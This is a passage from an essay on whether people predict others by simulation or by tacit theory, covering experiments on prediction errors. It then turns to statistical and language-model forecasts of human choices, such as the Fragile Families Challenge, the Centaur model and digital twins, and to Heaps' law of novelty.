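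Stich and Nichols were critics of simulation, but they gave one of the clearest accounts of how it would work. Normally, a person's decision-making system takes her beliefs and desires as inputs and passes its decisions to whatever controls her movements. To predict someone else, such as an opponent at chess, she would feed the system pretend beliefs and desires and run it "off-line", disconnected from those controls, so that she doesn't act on its decision. She might not notice doing this. The philosopher Robert Gordon gave the example of imagining footsteps in his basement and asking himself what to do. He has to pretend only that he hears them, because he already believes that nobody should be down there and dislikes the thought of an intruder. To predict what a neighbour would do, he would also have to adjust for relevant differences, such as the neighbour having a lodger in the basement.

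Alvin Goldman, another early defender of simulation, set two conditions under which it should succeed, in a passage quoted by Davies (1994) in *The Mental Simulation Debate*. The simulator must start from the same mental states as the other person, or relevantly similar ones, and the same kind of process must drive both minds. She will then reach the same decision even if she has no idea how the process works. So when a simulation goes wrong, either the starting states or the process must have differed, and much of the argument about the experiments is about which.

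People can use the same method to explain an act. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant starts talking to you in a foreign language. You can try out pretend beliefs and desires until some combination would have led you to do the same. He might think it is the only language you speak, or want to impress you, or want to make you laugh. What you know about him may rule out some of these, but usually several are left. Goldman thought that we then pick whichever would be most natural for us. This shortcut is sensible when the other person is much like us, but not when he has a purpose we would never have thought of.

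Gordon and Jane Heal proposed simulation independently in 1986, and Goldman followed in 1989. The three mean slightly different things by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman thinks that a simulator has to recognise her own mental states. The physician's friend would notice by introspection that her pretend deliberation had ended in an intention to leave, and would then ascribe that intention to the physician. Gordon thinks that the friend can imagine being the physician, decide in that role to leave, and expect the physician to leave, without introspecting or using the concept of an intention. Heal, more narrowly, reserves simulation mainly for states such as beliefs and desires, whose contents can give reasons for one another, and accepts that people rely on general knowledge for much of the rest. On her view, the friend can simulate what the physician will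 conclude from a letter about her pension, but presumably not how three nights without sleep will affect her.

The theory theory explains the same abilities by tacit knowledge of minds, which Davies compares to knowledge of grammar. Adults can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, and linguists explain this by saying that adults know rules they can't state. Goldman found it hard to believe that people know psychological laws in this way. Philosophers who tried to write down such laws had produced little of value, which would be odd if everyone used them constantly, and he doubted that four-year-olds could have learned them. But as Davies points out, one could raise the same objections to tacit rules of grammar, and few linguists have given up on those rules as a result.

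### Is simulation just a tacit theory?

If a theory can be tacit, simulation might turn out to be a theory. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, illustrates this problem by imagining that she can disconnect her heart and experiment on it. To predict someone else's pulse after they climb three flights of stairs, she gives her heart the corresponding inputs and gets the answer "120 beats per minute". She seems to have done this without any theory of hearts.

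Philosophers usually credit someone with tacit knowledge of a theory if, for each statement of the theory, something inside her helps cause her answers in the way the statement helps derive them. Heal's heart meets this condition because the size of its chambers affects some of her answers and the strength of its muscle affects others, just as changing one axiom of a written theory would change only some of its results. So she has a tacit theory of the heart simply because she has a heart she can consult. By the same reasoning, a person who consults her own mind has a tacit theory of minds, and the two sides have nothing left to disagree about.

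Goldman replied by distinguishing theory-driven simulation from process-driven simulation. Process-driven simulation works because the simulator's mind is like the other person's, whether or not she knows anything about either. He later added that the theory theory should mean that people have and use information about causal generalisations. This keeps the two views apart, but partly by making the theory theory more demanding, so someone could refute it without showing that simulation is right.

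Davies suggested looking at what the simulator imagines. If the friend imagines "I believe that my partner is about to retire", she is thinking about a belief, and a tacit theory of beliefs could produce the rest of the prediction. If she imagines only that the partner is about to retire, and works out what to do about it, she is thinking about partners and practices and need not use principles of psychology. Heal doubted that this was enough. The friend still begins with a thought about what the physician believes and ends with a thought about what the physician will do, and whatever connects the two could count as a tacit theory.

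Heal therefore asked instead whether thinking about people's thoughts about bank rates is a separate ability from thinking about bank rates. Theory theorists assume that it is, and that someone could have one without the other. Heal proposed that the first is an extension of the second. To work out what a banker will conclude from a rise in rates, you have to think about rates yourself. She concedes that people know some general truths about minds, for example that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but she doubts that anyone has a theory that predicts what particular beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. Such a theory would have to settle which of countless background facts matter in each case. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of this difficulty the frame problem, and Heal finds it hard to believe that all of us solved it as children.

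She doesn't claim to have proved that no such theory is possible. If she is right, though, we can simulate a person's reasoning only about matters that we can reason about ourselves. Even a close friend will simulate the physician badly if she knows nothing about how hospitals are paid. Collingwood's historian had the same limitation.

Stich and Nichols later wrote, in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, that simulation had too many varieties for it to be useful to ask which side wins. The mistakes a process leads to matter more to a forecaster than what the process should be called.

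### Quirks that observers fail to predict

Suppose people have an odd habit in how they choose that they don't know about. A forecaster who relies on a theory of minds will leave the habit out, because her theory doesn't mention it. But a forecaster who simulates uses her own mind, which has the same habit, so the habit should affect her predictions even though she doesn't know about it. If people regularly fail to predict such habits, that is evidence that they aren't simulating. Philosophers call this the *argument from error*.

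The first quirk they argued about came from a lottery. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described selling office workers $1 tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. She let 27 of them choose a card and gave cards to the other 26. Before the draw, she asked what they would sell their tickets for. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who chose their card wanted $8.67 on average and those who were given one wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

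Nichols, Stich and colleagues used this as a test in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They ran a version of the lottery and found a difference in selling prices. They also showed other people a videotape of the procedure, including the handing out of the tickets, a grammar exercise that filled the time, and the request for a price. They asked these observers to predict the price the person on the tape had written down, and the observers did not predict the difference.

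Anton Kühberger and three colleagues then tried four times to reproduce the difference in prices and failed every time. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes their complaint that they could find no published replication of Langer's study. They argued that nobody should use such a poorly understood effect to measure how accurate simulation is.

Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* that their argument held even if the effect was hard to reproduce. They said the effect might depend on culture, since Kühberger's participants were presumably Austrian and the others were American. In their own experiment, they argued, the buyers had shown a difference and the observers had seen everything that could have produced it. Observers who were simulating the buyers should therefore have predicted the difference,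 whatever its cause.

This goes too far. Two groups of people will often differ by chance, and neither simulation nor any other method can predict a chance difference. If the difference in prices was a fluke, the observers who predicted no difference were right about people in general. The argument therefore does depend on whether the effect is real, and the evidence for the effect has weakened. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments based on Langer's, with 10,825 participants in total, and found no sign that choosing made people feel more in control. In the last experiment, participants knew that three boxes were equally likely to contain a $1 prize, and they estimated the chances for each box. Only 19 percent of those who had chosen a box gave unequal estimates, compared with 36 percent of those who had been given one. When Monson and colleagues repeated this experiment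 with 3,064 people, the figures were 22.0 and 22.2 percent.

Klusowski and colleagues also noticed a flaw in experiments of this kind. Some people may believe that the middle ticket is luckier. If they can choose, they take it and value it more highly than someone else values a ticket picked at random. So people who choose may value their tickets more even if the act of choosing has no effect on them. Langer's result is therefore no longer a good basis for an argument about simulation, although the difference in the original lottery hasn't been proven a fluke, because these later experiments mostly didn't measure selling prices.

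Nichols and colleagues had a better example, from an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler. People tend to want more money for something once they own it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. Loewenstein and Adler let students examine a mug with their university's logo and asked some of them to imagine owning it and predict the price at which they would sell it. Then they gave everyone a mug and asked for their selling price, this time with real money involved. In one group, students predicted an average price of $3.73 but then asked for $5.40. Students who hadn't made a prediction asked for $6.46.

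The students were predicting their own responses a few minutes ahead, so a difference between two minds can't explain the error. Nichols and colleagues also think it implausible that the inputs were wrong, because if people can't even pretend to own a mug they have just been holding, it is hard to see how simulation could work as often as our predictions do. A defender of simulation could answer that imagining you own a mug is easy, but becoming attached to it requires actually having it. This reply seems plausible and preserves simulation as an account of what the students were doing, though their predictions were still wrong.

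### Errors in one direction

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) restated the argument without relying on any single experiment. She begins with a spiral waterslide that ends just above a pool. Many people think a rubber ring coming off the end will keep curving through the air, but it will go straight on. Someone who used a small model of the slide might also make mistakes, by releasing the ring carelessly or misreading where it fell, but these would scatter around the right answer. People who all make the same mistake probably share a false theory of motion.

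Saxe finds the same pattern in predictions about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult both saw that a bead had come from a dish of red and green beads, but only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought the bead was, most of the children said "red". If they had simulated the adult, they might have said that she didn't know, or carried over their own knowledge and said "green". Saxe concludes that they were using the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

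Adults also err in a consistent direction when they predict one another. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how responsible they were for various good and bad events in their marriage. On average, people took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they predicted that their spouses would claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples predicted an even larger bias.

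Defenders of simulation usually attribute mistaken predictions to wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this for some mistakes, such as assuming that other people know what we know. But she thinks defenders also have to explain why the inputs are wrong in a particular direction. If the explanation is that people's beliefs about minds affect which inputs they choose, then simulation depends on a theory.

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, tried to explain the direction of the errors without appealing to a theory. They suggest that simulators often leave out biases that affect the other person, because they aren't in the situation and don't feel its emotional force. Their main example is Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks.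 Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the strongest shock. Milgram described the set-up in detail to fourteen Yale psychology students and asked how many people out of a hundred would do that, and none said more than three. The students were calm when they made their predictions, while several participants were so tense that they had seizures.

This explanation has the advantage that someone could test it. If the lack of pressure is to blame, then observers who are under similar pressure should predict more obedience. It works less well for the married couples. The spouses being predicted were not very biased, so the predictors can't have gone wrong by leaving a bias out. They seem to have added one, and a general belief that people are self-serving is the obvious place for it to have come from. (For the children and the beads, Short and Riggs appeal instead to limits on how much a young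 child can process.)

Short and Riggs also point to a mistake that looks more like a product of simulation than of theory. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, experimenters asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed estimated that 60 percent of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 27 percent. If people predict others by starting from their own reactions, their estimates should differ in this way.

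It may not be much of a mistake, either. Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that your own decision is evidence about what people like you will do. If you thought every proportion of people agreeing was equally likely, learning that one person had agreed should raise your estimate from a half to two-thirds, and learning that one had refused should lower it to a third. The students' estimates were not far from these. On this reading, they used themselves as a sample of one, which is reasonable for anyone who lacks a larger sample.

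Stich and Nichols have since moved some way towards simulation. According to Saxe, they observed in a 2003 book that people predict some kinds of thinking well, such as which conclusion someone will draw from evidence, and others badly, such as biased decisions. They proposed initially presuming that people make the accurate predictions by simulation and the inaccurate ones in some other way. Saxe disagrees, because a rough theory can also be right most of the time. But their proposal fits Heal's restriction fairly well. We can follow someone's reasons by thinking about the same subject, and we do worse with influences that aren't reasons, such as having a mug in hand or a man in a white coat nearby. Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people use both methods, and the evidence seems to support this view.

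### Does imagining someone's situation make predictions more accurate?

People can use a method of prediction even if it isn't very accurate. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) compared imagining an event with learning how someone else had reacted to it. In one experiment, with 25 undergraduates, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. They saw either his photograph and a profile he had written, or only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Their predictions were more accurate when they saw the other woman's rating. A second experiment, in which 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had a similar result.

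The experiments show that one report from a similar person can be a better basis for prediction than a good deal of imagination. Both the participants and independent judges expected information about the event itself to lead to better predictions. But the experiments tested predictions of people's own feelings, not of other people's decisions, and photographs and profiles may be especially poor guides to a date with a stranger.

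*Perspective Mistaking* (Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people judge others more accurately when told to take their perspective. The tasks included judging emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would prefer. Most people asked beforehand expected the instruction to help, but it produced no consistent improvement and, if anything, made people slightly less accurate overall. It did make them rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In a final experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's perspective by talking to them.

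These results are weaker evidence against simulation than they first appear. People may simulate one another without being told to, in which case the experiments compared ordinary simulation with more deliberate simulation. Several of the tasks, such as spotting a fake smile, also have little to do with following anyone's reasons. But the results do count against the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They suggest that the physician's friend would learn more by talking with her for an hour than by spending an hour imagining her life.

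*Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (2017), an earlier set of experiments by Haotian Zhou, Elizabeth Majka and Epley, found a kind of simulation that did work. Participants predicted how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures. They could watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves, and were considerably more accurate when they looked at the pictures. Here too people misjudged the methods, thinking that faces revealed more than they did.

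Predictors who look at the same picture, instead of imagining it, have a real reaction to draw on. The students with the mugs were in a similar position once they were holding one. People's minds often seem to be good models of one another, as Goldman's account requires, but imagination seems to be a poor way of supplying the inputs. Stich and Nichols's wind tunnel allows for simulation that doesn't rely on imagination. They suggested that to predict whether a politician would obey an order to give someone shocks, you could put people who resemble him psychologically through an experiment like Milgram's and see what they do. This is also a simulation, but it takes place in a laboratory rather than in someone's head.

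A similar person who has been in the situation can give the kind of report that Gilbert's participants received. Records of a thousand people in that situation provide statistics, which computer models of human choice can also learn from. So simulation and prediction from regularities are less opposed in practice than in philosophy. But both of these better methods need a situation that somebody can enter.

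### When the end is still to be formed

Nearly all of these experiments involve familiar ends. The participants wanted money, a pleasant evening or the approval of an experimenter, and everyone who predicted their behavior had wanted the same things. The experiments show how well people anticipate decisions that serve such ends. They do not show how well people would anticipate an end that was new to the person pursuing it, let alone one that was new to everybody.

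There is reason to expect them to do worse. In Stich and Nichols's account, a simulator has to start by feeding the other person's desires into her own decision-making system. Their admittedly oversimplified sketch of the mind gives desires two sources. Some, such as thirst, come from the body. Others, such as wanting to go to the kitchen for a drink, are sub-goals that the decision-making system generates to satisfy a desire the person already has. The sketch leaves out anything like Kate's coming to want surgery for its own sake. A friend who simulated Kate at sixteen could have fed in her wish to settle on something, but not her wish to be a surgeon, because Kate didn't have it yet.

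The friend might still predict Kate's new end if her own deliberation produced it, and Goldman's two conditions allow for this. If she starts from mental states close enough to Kate's, and her mind works the same way, she should come to want what Kate comes to want. The difficulty is knowing how close those states must be. Predicting that someone will run from an intruder doesn't require a close match, since most ways of being frightened lead to running. But whether Kate ends up wanting to be a surgeon or a carpenter may depend on a teacher's remark, or on which book she happened to pick up. And when several outcomes seem possible, we tend to predict the one that would be natural for ourselves, as Goldman noted of the stranger in the restaurant.

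One way to use simulation here is to ask several people. Suppose ten of the physician's friends each imagine her situation and write down what they would found in her place. They will probably name ten different institutions, but if eight are for patients with several illnesses, that would be some evidence about the kind of institution she will found. This is a pattern prediction, and someone could score it. The evidence would be weaker than it looks if the friends all think alike, and worth very little if what sets the physician apart is that she thinks differently from them.

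Even a friend who thought of the right end might not be able to tell how much it would come to matter to the physician. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises this difficulty about our own choices. We often decide by imagining each option and comparing how much we would value living with it. Paul argues that this fails for choices such as whether to have a first child, because you can't know what having a child will be like until you have one. The experience may also change what you care about. If she is right, you can't learn by imagining the options how much to value each one, as an ordinary rational choice requires. Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to find out what that life is like and who you would become.

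The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who developed his view at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), replies that we can treat uncertainty about what we will value like any other uncertainty. Suppose you value your present life at 5. Among people like you who had a child, 60 percent came to value their new lives at 9 and 40 percent at 2. The expected value of having a child is then 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which you can compare with 5 without imagining parenthood. This makes the large assumption that we can measure the values of different people, and of one person before and after the change, on a common scale. Paul worries that under this kind of reply, people would make some of the most personal decisions of their lives from statistics about strangers, and not from their own point of view.

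That worry is serious for someone deciding how to live, but a forecaster doesn't need to share it, because she isn't trying to choose authentically on anyone's behalf. Gilbert's speed daters also give Pettigrew some support, since they predicted their own feelings better from another woman's report than from what they knew about the man. Paul's argument doesn't imply that nobody can predict what people will choose. Demographers can forecast roughly how many couples will have a first child next year, although none of the couples knows what it will be like.

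But Pettigrew's method needs people who have already been through the change. Kate could have asked surgeons whether they were glad they had become surgeons, and a forecaster could have asked them how they came to want that. Nobody has yet lived with the physician's new end. The nearest substitutes are people who founded other unprecedented things. The physician's friend might learn something from their reports about whether founders tend to stay attached to what they create, but not what the physician will come to want.

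## Statistical forecasts of choices and discoveries

A statistical forecast pools many reports like the one that helped Gilbert's speed daters, and researchers can now pool records of thousands of lives and millions of choices. A forecast built on these records is impressive only if it is much more accurate than a far simpler method, such as predicting the same outcome for everyone.

### Children's lives from nine to fifteen

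The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well researchers could predict individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition whose results they published in 2020. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the competition drew 160 models and used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Entrants had thousands of survey answers from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also had six facts from when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had experienced material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict the same six facts for other families.

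The organisers scored the entries by R², which compares a forecast's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every family. Predicting the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry for grades scored 0.19. If predicting the average was typically wrong by 0.7 of a grade point, the best entry was wrong by about 0.63. A simple regression an expert built from four variables did almost as well as the winners.

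To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The model predicted a grade point average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He went to school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. Another child, Bella, lost her father after the last survey the model used, and her mother became depressed. A girl called Hennessey had said in a survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it also covered many milder cases than hers.

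Lundberg and colleagues divide a forecaster's expected squared error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, and *learning error* is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people. Suppose four children with identical records get grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Predicting 3 for all four gives an average squared error of 0.5, and no algorithm can do better with those records. Predicting 2.5 raises the error to 0.75, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

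The error is "irreducible" only with these particular records. A survey taken in the term when Charles moved to the basement might have reduced it. The interviews also don't support the idea that people are hard to predict because they create new ends, since Charles wanted to play video games, a familiar end for a fifteen-year-old boy.

Recent work suggests that the six outcomes weren't an unlucky selection. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each one. The median R² was 0.03. They also compared each winning model with a regression on the single most useful variable, and the median improvement was 0.01. (They have so far used only half of the families, and plan to check the results on the other half.)

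A few outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² between 0.5 and 0.65. These included the child's height, the household's income, and whether the child's parents were married to each other. For height, the complicated methods added little. A regression on the child's sex scored 0.33, and adding the child's height relative to other nine-year-olds raised this to 0.62, the same as the winning model. The h-index, a measure of a scientist's career, is a similar case. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each, so the number can't fall, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes most of its apparent predictability to this. We can therefore forecast things that persist or accumulate very accurately without learning much about what anyone will decide.

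A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6 percent of families in the Challenge's training data had been evicted. A forecast that gives every family a 6 percent chance of eviction has an R² of about zero, because it doesn't distinguish between families. But if conditions stay the same, it will be roughly right that 60 families in a thousand will be evicted, which may be all a city needs to know to plan its shelters. The 20 percent chance that the physician leaves her practice is a forecast of this kind. It can be accurate for physicians like her as a group but give very little information about whether she will leave.

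*Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models working from essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments, though nobody knows whether this would hold for children at school today. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) introduced a challenge to predict who would have a child, partly because it was unclear whether the Fragile Families models had failed for lack of theory, for lack of cases, or because the outcomes can't be predicted.

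Cantrell and colleagues cite a result from Sivak and colleagues (2026) in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than government registers covering far more people, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. So knowing someone's end can improve a forecast more than knowing a very large number of facts about her circumstances. Asking about intentions doesn't help forecast an end the person hasn't formed yet, because she can't report it.

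### Ten million choices

Choices in the laboratory should be easier to predict, because the experimenter controls the situation and lists the options. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each person's session in ordinary language, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key she pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, people decided whether to plant trees in one of two gardens, and learned from their points which trees grow well in each garden.

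Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta had trained on a great deal of text. They kept its 70 billion parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of that number. They adjusted only the new parameters to make the keys that people had pressed more probable, ignoring how well the model predicted the rest of the text.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the choice that someone made a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models.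 It beat those models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

These participants were new to Centaur but the experiments weren't, so Binz and colleagues also tried unfamiliar ones:

- *A new story.* Centaur had seen a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and they tested it on the same task with magic carpets. It gave people's choices a typical probability of 60 percent, and a psychologists' model gave them 54 percent.
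- *A new structure.* In a gambling task with three options, the figures were 66 and 38 percent. Centaur had trained on similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but not with exactly three.
- *A new subject.* They had kept all experiments on logical reasoning out of the training data. On questions adapted from a law school admission test, Centaur gave people's answers a typical probability of 19 percent, and plain Llama gave them 15 percent.

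They report that Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model like Centaur could predict them fairly well from the last few key presses while ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even without any description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to choose J every time. A person would have pressed J, but Centaur kept predicting what people had done under the original instructions. It did worse than before, though it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks.

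Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, have since tested this objection on many more tasks. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, removed one kind of information at a time, and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. When they removed the instructions, the models kept an average of 84 percent of that advantage across 27 experiments. But when they replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing, as they did when given almost nothing but past choices.

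This is good evidence that such models use the content of the task. It may overstate the case a little, since a model might do badly on vague phrases like these simply because they are unfamiliar. Liu and Ding's result about instructions also still holds. The models seem to infer the task mainly from what happens during it.

Oh and Gobet's tests on unfamiliar experiments are more relevant here. All fourteen trained models beat the best model that had no training on human choices when tested on familiar experiments, but only three did on eighteen experiments from a newer collection. Size hardly mattered on familiar tasks, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, but larger models did clearly better on unfamiliar ones. Adding training data from more participants of the same kind helped little. Training on ten million choices therefore seems to teach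 a model much more about those 160 experiments than about people in general.

Even the unfamiliar experiments are far from testing whether a model can predict new ends, because the participant always chooses among options the experimenter has provided. If a participant got bored halfway through and began pressing the keys in the rhythm of a song, she would have adopted an end that was new, at least to her. But the data would contain only key presses to which the model had assigned low probability.

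### Models of particular people

Centaur predicts what a person will do from her earlier choices in the same session. Other researchers have tried to imitate particular people across many kinds of question. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study by Park, Zou and colleagues that first appeared in 2024, used an automated interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions from a long-running national survey. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

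People usually quote a figure of 85 percent from the early results. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares this with about 70 percent for models given only demographic facts such as age, sex and race, while *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83 and 74 percent. The 85 percent means that the model agreed with a person 85 percent as often as she agreed with herself two weeks later, not that it gave her answer 85 percent of the time.

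In a later revision, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave the plain percentages:

| Method | Agreement with the participant's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview only | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

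Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score about 75 percent (59.3/79.5) on the scale that produced the 85 percent figure. Demographic facts add almost nothing to that. The interview adds about ten percentage points, which is a real achievement given how inconsistent people are with themselves. But it didn't improve predictions in economic games played for real money, where a model given only demographic facts did about equally well. These games were the part of the study that most clearly required people to act rather than just give an opinion.

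Researchers call a model of this kind a *digital twin*. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then invited those people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The team measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, models given only demographic facts 0.746, a model given no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

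The twins captured little of what set people apart, but this measure does not show that. If three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that predicts 5 for all of them scores 0.89 without distinguishing between them. Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It would be 1 if the twins' answers rose and fell exactly with the people's, and 0 if they were unrelated. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographic facts only. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

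The 500 questions were therefore of some use, but much less than the word "twin" suggests. The twins were more useful for estimating the average answer. Their average was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as good as asking ten people.

Later studies have been more careful about how far their results extend. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports success with new people and new products but limits its claims to one task about prices. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) comes closer to real forecasting, because its models must predict the later answers of 6,276 members of a Dutch panel from what they said earlier. This design can test whether a model predicts people's changes of mind. But the panel members change from one listed answer to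 another, so even a perfect score would be evidence only about Kate's kind of change, in which someone adopts an end that many others already have.

### Law, simulation or neither

A model trained to imitate people doesn't fit easily into the old dispute. One reason to call what it does prediction from laws is that Centaur derives a probability from past regularities and the facts of the session, as the forecaster with a thousand physicians' records does. Nobody can state those regularities, but the same was true of the ones an experienced clinician relies on, and Scriven was still willing to count the clinician's skill as information. Park and colleagues also found that a conventional statistical method, which learned from other participants' answers to each question, scored 72.6 percent, practically the same as the 72.8 percent for the language model imitating each person.

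The statistical method, however, needs other people who have already answered the question, while the language model can attempt a question that nobody in the study has answered. In this it resembles the physician's friend, who doesn't need records of other physicians. Binz and colleagues also report that training made Centaur's internal states more closely related to human brain activity, as one might expect if it had come to work somewhat as people do.

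A better test of whether a model works like a copy is to let it make all the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can predict each next choice well and still behave nothing like a person in this test. In their example, one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap after fifty trials. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right about a sensible person on nearly every trial. But when the model makes the choices itself, it will keep choosing the wrong option long after the swap.

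Namazova and colleagues then ran Centaur on its own. In some runs of the swapping task it never switched, though they compared it there with a standard learning model, not real participants. It also made many more mistakes than people do in a card-sorting test that was not part of its training. In a third task, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people in that task, so the evidence is mixed. Still, a faithful copy of a person shouldn't need to see that person's choices at every step to keep behaving like them.

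Some critics think Centaur is neither a theory nor a simulation of the mind. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe it as a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions, and that even good predictions wouldn't explain anything. Oh and Gobet largely accept the point about explanation. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists know how much their theories are missing.

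Whether a model has learned laws or simulates reasoning matters to a forecaster only if knowing this helps her predict when the model will fail. If models like Centaur have learned regularities, they should do worse as situations become less like their training data. Oh and Gobet found that their smaller models lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar experiments, but they didn't report the same test for Centaur. If such a model copied human reasoning well enough, it might form the new end itself when put in the physician's situation. These experiments could not have detected that, because neither the model nor the person could pursue a goal that wasn't on the screen.

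### How often new things turn up

There are regularities about novelty itself. In a long text, words that haven't occurred before keep appearing, but less and less often. If D(n) is the number of distinct words among the first n, then roughly

D(n) = c × n^b, with b between 0 and 1.

This is *Heaps' law*, and something like it holds for many other records. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) gives b as about 0.45 for a collection of books and 0.78 for the tags people attached to web pages on a bookmarking site.

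Tria and Loreto (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, explain the pattern with a model in which one novelty makes others possible. They take this idea from Stuart Kauffman, who co-wrote the BookScan argument with the economists. The model works like drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each time you draw a ball, you put it back with some more of the same colour, so common colours become more common. If you have never drawn that colour before, you also add balls in several colours that weren't in the urn. As long as the second rule adds few enough balls compared with the first, the number of colours you have seen grows according to Heaps' law.

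Suppose someone sorts new charities into kinds, with b equal to 0.5 and c equal to 1. The first 10,000 charities will then include about 100 kinds. Quadrupling the number of charities to 40,000 will only double the number of kinds, to about 200. At that point, the chance that the next charity will be of a new kind is the slope of the curve, 0.5/√40,000, or 1 in 400. This is a better estimate than the forecaster had for her leftover category of "other", and she could test it on the next few thousand charities.

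The law predicts the rate at which new items appear, but not what they will be. The urn model labels a new colour only as "colour 201", and the mathematics would be the same whether that colour stood for a hospice or a choir. Popper could accept all of this, and it is a clear example of what Hayek meant by pattern prediction.

The law might also hold very well for records of new ends even if none of those ends were new in the strict sense. A word that is new to a book is usually one the author learned as a child. Whether a charity counts as a new kind depends on how finely someone sorts charities, and finer categories would produce a different curve.

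### Which discoveries, and who will make them

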